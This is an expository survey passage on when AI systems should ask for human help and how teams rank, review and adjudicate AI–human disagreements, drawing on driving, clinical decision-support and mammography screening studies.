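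In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) call the difference between a robot's action and a human's a flawed measure of risk. A robot arm can safely take a different path through empty space, but the same difference can ruin its attempt to grasp an object. With their method, the robot asks for help when a committee of networks detects an unfamiliar situation or when a separate model estimates that the robot will probably fail at its task. The second test can catch a familiar but delicate step, such as moving a fork toward someone's mouth.

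The supervisor chooses how often the robot may ask for help, and the software sets its thresholds to match. At a rate of 1%, the robot asks when a situation is less familiar or riskier than 99% of those it has encountered. A team with a fixed number of reviewers could set the cutoff for its queue in the same way. But such a cutoff always selects about the same share of cases, so the queue would fill with harmless cases when there are few real dangers and would leave out some dangerous cases when there are many.

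ThriftyDAgger completed every trial when human help was available, both in simulation and on a real robot that routed a cable. In a study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. The people did 58% better on their own task, and the robots 80% better on theirs, than with the next best method. Estimating the risk of failure is probably harder in driving, because a robot can fail at a practice task hundreds of times but cars rarely crash.

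### A rule with a mathematical guarantee

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies learning from a demonstrator without assuming, as earlier theory does, that the learner can start over after a failure. The learner keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator and weights each by how well it has predicted the demonstrator's choices. At each step, it considers only the plausible models. A model is plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models with at least that weight, so a smaller α lets the learner consider more models.

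The learner takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the learner asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. The table applies this rule to two plausible models of a driver who can brake or continue.

| Probability of braking in each model | Learner brakes | Learner continues | Learner asks |
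|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, both models predict that the driver brakes half the time, so the learner also brakes half the time and never asks. Like mutual information, the probability of asking depends on how much the models disagree, not on randomness that both predict.

Cohen and colleagues proved three main results. The first limits the questions. If *q* is the probability of asking at a given step, *A* the number of possible actions, and *w* the true model's initial weight, then

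expected sum of *q*³ over all steps ≤ *A* × (24/*w* + 12) / α³

The sum is finite even over an unlimited number of steps, so the learner must ask less and less often. The second result is that the true model stays on the plausible list forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*. The third is that an event extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control stays unlikely with the learner in control. This covers disasters that nobody thought to list, provided the demonstrator would almost never have caused them.

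These limits are extremely loose. Suppose there are two actions, the true model starts with a weight of 0.01, and α is 0.0001, which keeps the true model on the list with 99% probability. The limit on questions is then about 5 × 10¹⁵, so a learner making ten decisions a second could ask about every one for 15 million years without exceeding it. The guarantee about unlikely events is no tighter, since with these numbers it applies only to events whose probability under the demonstrator has tens of thousands of zeros after the decimal point.

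Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on the initial weight as a weakness and suggest watching the demonstrator for a while first. If that raised the true model's weight to 0.5, and α rose to 0.005, the 15 million years would shrink to about three.

In a small simulation, the learner did far better than the limits require. It imitated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and chose among about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 times per run, and no client ever left. Most steps needed no recommendation, and 487 is about 4% of the steps that did.

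The proofs also assume that the true demonstrator is one of the models on the list. The simulation was designed to meet this assumption, but no list will contain an exact model of a human driver. The results about events also require that other people react to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. Even if every assumption held, the learner would only be about as safe as its demonstrator, since it is meant to copy human behavior.

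A team could still use the probability of asking as a score for logged cases. In silent running the person makes every decision, so the team could update the weights at every step, not only when the learner asks. But driving models have too many possible settings to list, so the team would have to replace the full list with a small committee and would lose the guarantee.

### Does choosing beat random selection in driving?

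Lu, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested this in *ActiveAD* for end-to-end driving, in which a single model turns camera images into a planned path. Each method chose which of the 700 training scenes in nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second driving scenes, people would label. The researchers then compared the trained models' planned paths with recorded human driving and checked the paths for collisions.

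The three standard methods in the comparison choose scenes for variety. Coreset picks scenes that cover the full range of the model's internal features, VAAL picks images unlike those already labeled, and ActiveFT picks a representative set all at once.

| Method | Collisions with 20% of scenes | Collisions with 30% | Distance from human path with 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.54% | 0.37% | 0.78 m |
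| Coreset | 0.43% | 0.54% | 0.73 m |
| VAAL | 0.40% | 0.35% | 0.81 m |
| ActiveFT | 0.44% | 0.39% | 0.78 m |
| ActiveAD | 0.39% | 0.21% | 0.68 m |

Trained on all the scenes, the model had a collision rate of 0.25% and an average distance of 0.70 meters, so ActiveAD matched full training with 30% of the data. Lu and colleagues conclude that the standard methods had no significant advantage over random selection. The results with 30% of the data fit that conclusion, but with 20%, all three methods had fewer collisions than random selection. Coreset's collision rate also rose when it received more data, which suggests that chance accounts for some of these differences.

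ActiveAD starts with a tenth of the scenes, chosen to cover different weather, light, maneuvers and speeds. It then scores the remaining scenes on how far the model's planned path is from the human's, how close that path comes to other road users, and how uncertain the model is about what nearby road users will do. The first of these is the kind of disagreement that silent running records. After the same varied start, choosing scenes by that measure alone gave a collision rate of 0.35% with 30% of the scenes labeled, barely below the 0.37% for random selection. Adding closeness to other road users reduced the rate to 0.26%, and adding uncertainty as well reduced it to 0.21%.

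Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, also nearly matched the performance of full training with 30% of nuScenes. They chose scenes in which the model's internal representation of the road and other vehicles changed most from frame to frame. But they copied the figures for the other methods from Lu and colleagues, so their paper doesn't independently confirm that standard methods perform poorly.

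Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) provide a better check in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*. They ran every method themselves, two or three times per setting. Their starting model, trained on 1,000 ten-second clips, scored 72.0 out of 100 on a combined measure of safety, progress and comfort. The table shows the scores after they added more clips.

| Clips added | Random | Most uncertain | Most varied (Coreset) | MOSAIC |
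|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 72.8 | 70.8 | 76.3 | 77.4 |
| 1,000 | 75.8 | 71.1 | 80.5 | 81.7 |
| 4,000 | 80.4 | 73.5 | 83.6 | 84.3 |

Choosing the clips the model was most uncertain about worked worse than choosing at random. With 250 or 1,000 extra clips, the model even scored below its starting point. This may be because uncertainty was measured as the entropy of a single model's choice among candidate paths, which is high whenever several paths are acceptable. Coreset clearly beat random selection, which conflicts with its mixed results in the earlier test.

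MOSAIC, the researchers' own method, divides the clips into groups, for example by city. It uses small trial runs to estimate how much adding clips from each group would raise the score, and keeps adding clips from whichever group has the largest estimated gain. On a second, more carefully selected dataset, training on 2,400 clips chosen by MOSAIC matched training on all 4,141 available clips, using 42% fewer. A simpler version that added the clips on which the model drove worst did about as well up to 800 clips but did worse beyond that, possibly because it kept choosing similar ones.

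Neither Lu's nor Dimlioglu's team tested a committee, so their results don't contradict NVIDIA's success with one on night images. But they suggest that developers should compare their selection method with random selection on their own data before relying on it. Both teams measured average driving quality, which reveals little about rare dangers.

### Correcting for selective labeling

Labeling only selected cases gives a distorted picture of the whole log. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 disagreements in a log have high scores, and reviewers label a random half of those and 5% of the rest.

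| | Cases | Chance of review | Reviewed | Dangerous cases found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 100 | 200 |
| Low scores | 9,000 | 5% | 450 | 9 | 180 |
| All | 10,000 | | 950 | 109 | 380 |

Among the reviewed cases, 11.5% are dangerous. But the reviewers were ten times as likely to pick a high-scoring case as a low-scoring one, so this figure greatly overstates the rate in the whole log. Importance weighting corrects for this by counting each case as 1 divided by its chance of selection. A dangerous case with a high score counts as 1/0.5 = 2 cases, and one with a low score counts as 1/0.05 = 20. This gives an estimate of 380 dangerous cases, or 3.8% of the log, nearly half of them with low scores.

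The same correction works in training. A model that learns from the reviewed cases alone may brake too often, because braking was necessary far more often in them than on the road. Engineers can multiply the model's error on each case by the same weight:

weighted error = (1/*N*) × Σ (error on a reviewed case / its chance of review)

Here *N* is the number of cases in the whole log. On average, this equals the error the model would have if reviewers had labeled everything. CAL doesn't need the correction as long as its labels are correct, because it can fill in the answers for all the cases it skips.

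Importance weighting only works if every case has some chance of being selected. If a team reviews only the 1,000 highest-scoring cases, every other case has zero chance, and no weight can correct for that. The team also has to record each case's chance of selection at selection time, because that chance may be impossible to reconstruct after the scoring model changes.

Large weights make the results less stable. If the reviewers in the example had found six or 12 dangerous cases among the low scores, the estimated total would have been 320 or 440. Weights also magnify labeling mistakes. Wrongly labeling 1% of the low-scoring cases as dangerous would add four or five false finds and raise the estimate by about 90. Extra votes are therefore especially useful for low-scoring cases that a reviewer has marked as dangerous.

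Training with these weights partly undoes the emphasis on unusual cases that the selection was meant to create. Each kind of case counts as much as it does in the log, so a danger that makes up one case in 10,000 has little influence on the model. A safety team that wants such a danger to count for more can multiply each case's weight by a second factor for how much harm a mistake would cause, and keep the unmodified weights for estimating how common each kind of case is.

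## Sorting the queue by rarity, difficulty and danger

Suppose a fleet records 10,000 disagreements a day, of which 20 are safety signals, and reviewers have time for 100. If the reviewers pick cases at random, they see 1% of the log and find a signal about once every five days. If they instead review the top 100 from a ranking that places 12 of the 20 signals there, they find 60 times as many.

Such a ranking has to keep more than 99% of the harmless cases out of the top 100, and reviewers still miss eight signals a day. If the missed signals vary, similar ones will probably reach the top on another day, but if they are always of one kind, reviewers may never see an example of that kind.

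### From the log to the reviewers

A team can sort a day's disagreements in six steps.

1. Merge near-duplicates. If a driver waits 20 seconds behind a parked van and the software would have gone around it, a car that compares decisions ten times a second logs 200 disagreements. Reviewers need only one of them, but the team should store the count because it shows how common the problem is.
2. Drop cases with faulty inputs, such as images from a camera covered in mud.
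3. Score rarity, meaning how little the case resembles the training data.
4. Discount difficulty, by lowering the score of cases that would stay ambiguous however much data the model had.
5. Score possible harm, by estimating what would have happened with the software in control. One measure is how hard the car would have had to brake to avoid a collision.
6. Fill the day's review slots with the highest combined scores, leaving a few for cases drawn at random.

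Without the merging step, one long wait behind a van could take all 100 slots. The team has to remove faulty inputs before scoring rarity, because a broken sensor produces data unlike anything in the training set. Astronomers who search telescope records for unusual objects have this problem too. Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues (2026) report in *SNAD* that 68% of the outliers they examined in one earlier study were faulty data. The team should still count the cases it drops and look at a few of them. In the kidney trial, the input was the problem, and a filter that silently removed every odd image would have hidden it.

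### Why uncertainty is a poor guide to danger

A model can be unsure about things that don't matter, such as whether there is a car behind a hedge 80 meters away on a road the driver is about to leave. Ye, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *VLMine*, a study from the self-driving company Cruise, point out that distant and partly hidden vehicles constantly produce uncertain predictions. A list sorted by uncertainty therefore fills up with these vehicles, and the unusual cases end up further down.

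A model can also be confident and dangerous. Software that has learned to drive at 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone may do so with low uncertainty, and every member of a committee trained on the same data may choose the same speed. Danger depends on the decision's consequences, which an uncertainty score doesn't measure.

### Waymo's Rare Example Mining

*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) is an influential attempt from Waymo to separate rare cases from hard ones. The researchers worked with software that detects vehicles in lidar data. It was good at finding ordinary cars but much worse at finding unusual vehicles, such as flatbed trailers. Both kinds carry the label "vehicle," so counting labels doesn't show which ones are rare, and the researchers devised two scores that do.

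The density score measures how unusual an object looks to the detector. For each object, the detector computes a set of internal numbers, called features, and similar objects have similar features. Another model then estimates how densely objects are packed around any given point in the space of features. The score is

rarity = −log *p*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the density at the object's features, *x*. An ordinary sedan has many close neighbors and gets a low score. If the density around a trailer is a thousand times lower, its score is higher by the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.9.

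The model that estimates the density is a normalizing flow. It learns a reversible transformation that turns the complicated spread of features into a simple bell-shaped one, where the density is easy to calculate. If *z* is the transformed version of *x*, then

log *p*(*x*) = log *p*(*z*) + log |det(*dz*/*dx*)|

The last term corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around that point. Earlier researchers applied flows directly to images and found that the flows sometimes assigned higher likelihoods to unfamiliar pictures than to familiar ones. Applying the flow to the detector's features avoided this. For example, the flow gave lower densities to vehicles recorded in a different, mostly rainy location.

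The filtered variance score is the variance in the confidence that a committee of five detectors, differing only in their random starting points, assigns to an object. A missed object counts as zero confidence. Objects score zero unless they have more than 200 lidar points and are within 50 meters. If three detectors find a truck with 90% confidence and two miss it, the variance is 0.19. The truck keeps that score at 30 meters with 900 lidar points, but gets zero at 80 meters, where the detectors probably disagree only because it is far away.

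The researchers tested the scores on a public collection of 20-second driving scenes. The detector started with human labels for 10% of the training data. Each method then chose 1,268 more tracks (objects followed through a scene) for people to label, about 3% of the rest. After choosing a track, the algorithm discarded every other detection that overlapped with it, to avoid choosing the same truck repeatedly. The researchers used vehicles longer than 7 meters as a stand-in for rare ones.

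| Tracks chosen by | Share that were large vehicles | Average precision, all vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 2.6% | 87.3 |
| Hard examples | not reported | 86.5 |
| Committee variance | 13.7% | 86.9 |
| Filtered variance | 24.6% | 88.6 |
| Density | 30.6% | 88.2 |
| Density, with the same filter | 31.9% | not tested alone |

The hard-example method did slightly worse than random selection, even with the unfair advantage of using the correct answers to find vehicles that the detector had missed or was unsure of. Plain committee variance also did slightly worse, although it found five times as many large vehicles. Removing distant and barely visible objects nearly doubled the share of large vehicles and moved the result above random selection. The differences in precision are only a point or two, but they fit the idea that a model learns little from labels for hard cases.

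The best-known result is a 30.97% gain in average precision on large vehicles, from 43.6 to about 57.1. A detector trained entirely on human labels scored 60.2. For the detectors that scored 43.6 and 57.1, a more powerful program labeled the vehicles that people hadn't. The first had none of the extra human labels, so the 30.97% combines the benefit of having more human labels with the benefit of choosing them well. With about twice as many extra labels, the detector matched the one trained entirely on human labels.

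Length is only one way for a vehicle to be unusual. When the team chose the vehicles that the detector predicted to be largest, detection of large vehicles improved, but overall precision fell to 86.5. Teams that decide in advance what a rare case looks like risk a similar loss. Some of the rarest objects were labeling mistakes, so a search for rarity can also uncover faulty data that earlier checks missed.

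The filter was designed for choosing training data and would be unsafe for finding dangerous cases. A car moving at 30 meters per second needs about 60 meters to stop even if it brakes hard, at 7.5 m/s², so it has to react to some objects before they come within 50 meters. A pedestrian hidden behind a van also reflects few laser pulses. A safety team should move hard cases to a separate list instead of deleting them. The remedy for a dangerous case may be to drive more slowly or add a sensor.

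### Describing scenes in words

More recent methods often use vision-language models. VLMine uses one to describe each image, reduces the description to keywords, and counts how often each keyword appears in the whole collection. For street scenes, an image's score depends on its rarest keyword. A street with ten cars and one horse therefore scores high because of the horse, but would score lower if the method averaged over all the keywords.

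Ye and colleagues did not ask the model directly whether an image was unusual, because its answer would reflect what is rare in its own training data, and that may be common in the fleet's data. They found that the keyword score was nearly independent of the uncertainty scores, while two uncertainty scores were closely correlated with each other. Keywords can therefore reveal cases that a committee misses. In tests on photographs and driving data, the method improved on earlier ones by 10% to 50%.

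They also proposed Pareto mining, which combines scores without weights. It first takes every case that no other case beats, where one case beats another if it scores at least as high on every measure and higher on at least one. It then removes those cases and repeats the process.

| Case | Rarity | Uncertainty | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | First round |
| B | 5 | 5 | First round |
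| C | 4 | 4 | Second round |

Case C waits because B scores higher on both measures. A team could apply the same method to rarity and possible harm, but the method would then select the day's rarest case even if it was harmless. The team would still have to decide how much rarity should matter, even without using weights.

Variations on this approach are now common. For a set of test scenes, *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) used a language model to pick out the elements of each scene, scored each element by how few scenes contained it, and had people check the top of the list. Xu and colleagues at Waymo used fixed rules and language models to search driving logs covering millions of miles, and sorted the results into 11 categories, such as construction zones and debris on the road. *SearchAD* (2026) provides a test for software that finds rare objects from a written description or an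 example image. Such software makes it easy to look for more cases of a known danger, but someone has to think of the danger first.

A language model can also assess harm separately from rarity. *nuReasoning* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to examine 30-second clips from a car's front camera. The model describes the scene and the car's behavior, lists anything unusual, assesses safety and rarity separately, and gives the clip a score from 1 to 10. An oddity counts only if it clearly changed how the car drove, for example by making it brake or swerve. This rule excludes clips of strange but irrelevant things, such as an unusual vehicle parked in a driveway.

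But for silent running, that rule would exclude some of the most important cases. If the driver didn't notice a pedestrian and kept going, the car's behavior didn't change, and the clip would get a low score. The team would have to ask whether the oddity should have changed how the person drove, or whether it would have changed how the software drove. The process also examines only one frame per second, and a car in a city can travel 15 meters between frames.

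### Learning from reviewers' verdicts

The scores described so far don't change when reviewers dismiss cases. In *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery*, Das, Wong and colleagues developed a ranking that changes after every verdict. They observe that unusual cases are often unimportant and that important ones don't always look unusual. An expert reviews the top case and marks whether it is of interest, the program adjusts the ranking, and this repeats until the expert's time runs out. The aim is to find as many important cases as possible along the way, whereas most active learning aims to train the best model.

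The ranking combines many simple detectors, each of which measures how unusual a case is in one respect. All the detectors start with equal weight. When the expert calls a case harmless, the program reduces the weight of the detectors that ranked it highly. It tries to keep confirmed finds in the top 3% of scores and dismissed cases below that, while keeping the weights as close to equal as possible.

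As a simplified example, suppose one detector responds to unusual lighting and another to unusually small gaps between vehicles.

| Case | Lighting | Gap | Score with equal weights | Score with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset glare on an empty road | 8 | 2 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Truck cutting in closely | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

The reviewer sees the sunset first and dismisses it. The program then gives less weight to lighting and more to gaps, which moves the truck to the top. The dismissal is therefore useful even though the reviewer has not yet found a danger.

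*Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries* (Ishida, Kornilov and colleagues, 2019) tested the method with human experts. The team searched 1,999 records of supernovae (exploding stars) for rare types and for objects that were not supernovae. Two astronomers who had not worked on the software examined 40 candidates from each method. Random selection produced 2 finds, a standard anomaly detector 6, and the version that learned from the astronomers' verdicts 11. One of the 11 looked unusual only because its record contained wrong measurements, so the real advantage was probably 10 to 6. The benefit also took time to appear, since the learning version's first find was its 14th candidate.

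In *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization*, Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues tested a simpler version on a problem closer to a search for safety signals, using activity logs from three computers that a security team had attacked as an exercise. On one of them, only 42 of about 137,000 programs, files and network connections were part of the attack. The table shows the average number of cases an analyst had to review to reach the first malicious one.

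| Computer | Fixed ranking | Ranking that learns from verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 61.8 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 41.4 | 21.0 |

The analysts in this test were simulated and, unlike real reviewers, always gave the correct verdict. Even so, most of the malicious items were still undetected after 500 reviews because they behaved much like ordinary ones. This is less of a problem in computer security, where finding one malicious item can lead an investigator to the rest of the attack, than in driving, where finding one danger doesn't usually reveal others.

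A ranking program that learns from reviewers' verdicts also learns their priorities. In a test on simulated data, Ishida and colleagues narrowed the definition of an interesting object to one type. The program then found 11 objects of that type, compared with 5 under the broader definition. This is useful if the reviewers are looking for the right things, but if they dismiss every case of speeding, the program will learn to stop showing them speeding.

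### Deciding which chest X-rays come first

The Manchester chest X-ray study shows how a hospital can set priorities before an AI affects anyone's care. The software has no "cancer" finding, so Bramley and colleagues had to decide which of its findings should move an X-ray to the front of the queue.

The supplier and senior clinicians first sorted the findings into three groups. Critical findings might need urgent action and would always get priority, whether or not they suggested cancer. A middle group of 41 might deserve priority, and the rest would not. For each finding, the team then calculated a prevalence ratio:

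prevalence ratio = share of lung cancer patients with the finding / share of ordinary referrals with the finding

If a finding appeared in 20% of the cancer patients and 2% of ordinary referrals, its ratio would be 10. A lung mass had one of the highest ratios. Spinal arthritis and thinning bones were also more common among the cancer patients, but those patients were 71 on average, compared with 60 for the other group. A program that ranked findings by this ratio alone would partly have sorted patients by age.

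The team tested lists ranging from only the 18 middle-group findings with a ratio above 5 to the whole group. Radiologists, lung doctors and other specialists from the seven trusts then reviewed the ratios and chose 32 findings. Their list flagged about 2,250 fewer of the 13,802 X-rays than the list of 41 did, but about two of the estimated 138 cancers would no longer be at the front of the queue.

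This review covered only the list of findings. Nobody reread the flagged X-rays, so the study can't show whether some of the apparent false alarms were cancers that the original readers missed. The team also chose the 32 findings using the same patients on whom it measured the results, and the software's maker had an author on the paper. A test in another region would provide stronger evidence.

Choosing the shorter list involved a value judgment, because it lets staff reach the flagged X-rays sooner but delays diagnosis for a few people with cancer. Patients with other conditions may wait longer under either list. The data can show how large these effects are, but someone has to decide how much each matters. In Manchester, a named group of clinicians made that decision and published the figures they based it on.

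### Speeding as a low priority

A company's priorities are harder to see from outside. Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy of Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla data labelers and a former engineer for an investigation that Carrier Management (2026) republished in May. The labelers had reviewed video from cars using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance software. The software was controlling these cars rather than running silently, but Tesla still had to decide which clips deserved attention.

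Five of the former employees said that the clips regularly showed speeding and that engineers and others above them treated it as a low priority. One reported a car traveling at 60 mph in a 25 mph zone, which makes the braking distance nearly six times as long. A dedicated group, known informally as the "trauma team," reviewed near-misses with pedestrians. Four former employees said that managers often started new projects after news reports or social media posts showed the software making a mistake, so publicity was in effect another criterion for setting priorities.

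Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions, so its reasons are unknown. Reuters did not see the videos, and each labeler saw only the clips that managers assigned. The Next Web's *The people who trained Tesla's self-driving AI won't ride in it* (2026) adds that unusual roads and lighting received more attention than speeding, but the Reuters article doesn't make that comparison. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that, in separate tests around Brussels, a Belgian road-safety group found the software exceeding the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested. This supports the labelers' description of the driving, but not their account of the company's priorities.

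Speeding would also rank low in many of the systems described above. It is common, so it gets a low rarity score, and the software may show no uncertainty about it. Human drivers speed too, so it may not produce a disagreement in silent running. Its harm ranking depends on what the team counts as harm. The table uses invented figures for a fleet's daily log.

| Type of case | Cases a day | Chance of serious injury per case | Expected injuries a day |
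|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss with a pedestrian | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| Speeding by 15 km/h | 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 |

If the team ranks individual cases, each near-miss is 100 times as important as a case of speeding, so speeding never reaches the reviewers. Speeding comes first if the team ranks types of case instead, because it does five times as much total harm as near-misses. A team might still put near-misses first because the people at risk are on foot and gain nothing from the car's speed, but it should make that choice openly.

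Treating speeding as a priority wouldn't require many review slots. Reviewers could confirm the problem from a handful of clips, and the count stored when the team merged duplicates would show its scale. Watching more clips after that wouldn't help the team decide whether to fix it.

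## Finding out who was right

Once a disagreement reaches the front of the queue, someone has to decide whether the AI, the human, both or neither was right, a step called adjudication. Teams have four main ways to do this, and each leaves some questions unanswered.

| Method | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blind expert review | Whether qualified people accept a decision when they don't know who made it | Whether the decision would have worked, and mistakes that most experts make |
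| A third reader | Which of two answers to act on | Whether the third reader is right about an ambiguous case |
| The later outcome | Whether the disease or hazard was really there | What would have happened if people had followed the AI |
| Replay in simulation | Whether the AI's action could have caused or prevented a collision | How real people would have reacted |

### A blind comparison in primary care

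Reviewers may trust an answer too much or too little if they know it came from a machine, so a fair review hides the source. Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ran such a review at an American health system. Using about 509,000 visits by patients aged 65 or over, they had trained a neural network to predict which of 669 diagnoses and 1,000 orders, such as blood tests and scans, a clinician would record. They gave a second version extra training on visits to 25 clinicians whom colleagues had named as especially good diagnosticians.

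Ten primary-care clinicians then each reviewed 80 later visits. For each visit they received one list of diagnoses and orders, which came from the general model, the peer-based model or the clinician who had seen the patient. They marked every item they disagreed with and added anything they thought was missing, and the researchers counted both as disagreements.

| Source of the list | Visits reviewed | Median disagreements about diagnoses | Median disagreements about orders |
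|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 266 | 1 | 1 |
| Peer-based model | 267 | 1 | 2 |
| Actual clinician | 266 | 1 | 0 |

The team had decided in advance to call two sources equivalent if they differed by less than one disagreement per visit. Both models met this standard for diagnoses but not for orders, where they averaged 1.3 and 1.4 more disagreements than the clinicians. The models' lists of orders were longer, which gave reviewers more to object to.

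A margin of one is generous when the typical list drew only one disagreement about diagnoses. The general model averaged 0.31 more of these disagreements than the clinicians did (90% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.53), so its diagnoses were probably slightly worse. Much of its accuracy came from the patient's earlier diagnoses. Without them, its average AUC across all the diagnoses fell from 0.90 to 0.65. Reviewers may have accepted many of its suggestions because these were conditions the patient was already known to have.

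The clinicians' own lists make the results interpretable. Reviewers raised an objection or two to the models' lists in an average visit, but they objected to real clinicians' diagnoses nearly as often. The models would have looked careless if reviewers had seen only the models' lists.

This design compares sources across many visits, but it can't settle a particular disagreement because each reviewer saw only one answer per visit. To settle one, a team would show reviewers both answers, unlabeled and in random order. Even then, reviewers could only say which answer looked better to them, and the model had learned to imitate people much like the reviewers.

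### AI Consult and its silent comparison group

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gave about half of its clinicians a tool called AI Consult in early 2025. The tool uses a large language model to check the notes at several points in each visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one, which the clinician must acknowledge before going on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool also ran in shadow mode for the clinicians without access, logging the alerts they would have received.

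At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. After Penda improved the software and coached the clinicians who could see the alerts, the share fell to 20% in their group and stayed at about 40% in the silent group.

This shows that clinicians acted on the alerts, but they could have been following bad advice. To check, 108 physicians who didn't know the tool existed rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The table shows how often they found an error for each color of final alert.

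| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient history | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

Errors in diagnosis and treatment were about twice as likely with a red alert as with a green one. For tests, the alert color did not predict errors. When the diagnosis had a red alert, the physicians found no error more than half the time. They also found a treatment error in a third of the visits where the tool had no objection, and a log of disagreements would have left out these cases.

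The physicians' verdicts were inconsistent. Two physicians rated the same visit in 1,387 cases, and Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.22 to 0.29. In roughly one visit in three, they disagreed about whether there was a diagnostic error, so one physician's verdict on one visit is weak evidence. Inconsistent ratings can still reveal a difference between two large groups, and Korom and colleagues found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who saw the alerts.

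*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later randomized trial of the tool, measured patient outcomes. It defined treatment failure as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care or suffering a safety event within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were so rare that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Penda switched the tool off in the control group this time, so there were no silent alerts to compare.

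Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts for the trial. They judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They considered the clinician's response to the alert justified in only 28% of cases, even though clinicians had followed the advice at least partly in 77%, so partial compliance evidently often fell short of what the experts wanted. Unlike the physicians in the earlier study, these experts knew what the AI had advised and may have favored it. They also had an easier question to answer, because advice can be appropriate even when the clinician made no error.

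### Second looks in breast screening

In many countries, two radiologists read each screening mammogram, and if they disagree, a third reader or a meeting decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Two breast screening programs added an AI to this process and used its output rather than running it silently. Both recorded how often the AI and the radiologists turned out to be right when they disagreed.

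*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study in which radiologists at 12 German screening sites could choose to use a viewer with built-in AI. The software labeled the least suspicious mammograms "normal." It also had a "safety net" alert, which appeared only after a radiologist had judged a mammogram clear that the software rated highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The table covers the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the viewer.

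| | AI suspicious, radiologist saw nothing | AI normal, sent to a meeting anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 2,233 | 8,032 |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 337 | 1,885 |
| Recalls per cancer | 2.7 | 95 |

When the software was confident, its objections were right much more often than the radiologists' objections. But the clinics would have missed 20 cancers if they had accepted the software's result over the radiologists' on mammograms it classified as normal. The comparison also leaves out the roughly 40% of mammograms that the software didn't classify because it wasn't confident either way.

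The radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check after two to three years. Even a confirmed cancer doesn't fully show who was right, because 61 of the 204 cancers were abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have caused harm. In those cases, the AI correctly flagged abnormal tissue but may have been wrong about the need for treatment.

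PRAIM's comparison between groups is less certain than these counts. Cancer detection was 17.6% higher with the AI, but radiologists could see the "normal" labels before choosing a viewer, and some used the AI viewer mainly for easy cases. The researchers had to correct for this statistically.

At four sites in Hungary, the AI was used only after two radiologists had read the mammogram. If neither reading had led to a recall but the AI flagged the mammogram, another radiologist reviewed it. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes three phases of the rollout. The extended pilot includes the months of the initial pilot, so the first two rows of the table overlap.

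| Phase | Women screened | Flagged for another look | Extra recalls | Cancers found | Recalled without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial pilot | 3,746 | 396 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Extended pilot | 9,112 | 1,024 | 22 | 13 | 9 |
| Routine use | 15,953 | 1,186 | 48 | 11 | 37 |

In routine use in Hungary, the extra radiologist reviewed 108 mammograms for each cancer found, compared with 11 alerts per cancer in Germany. The Hungarian sites used a much looser threshold, flagging 7% of mammograms, while the German radiologists saw an alert for less than 1%. Ng and colleagues calculated that a stricter setting would have cut the 1,186 reviews to 457 and missed only one of the 11 cancers.

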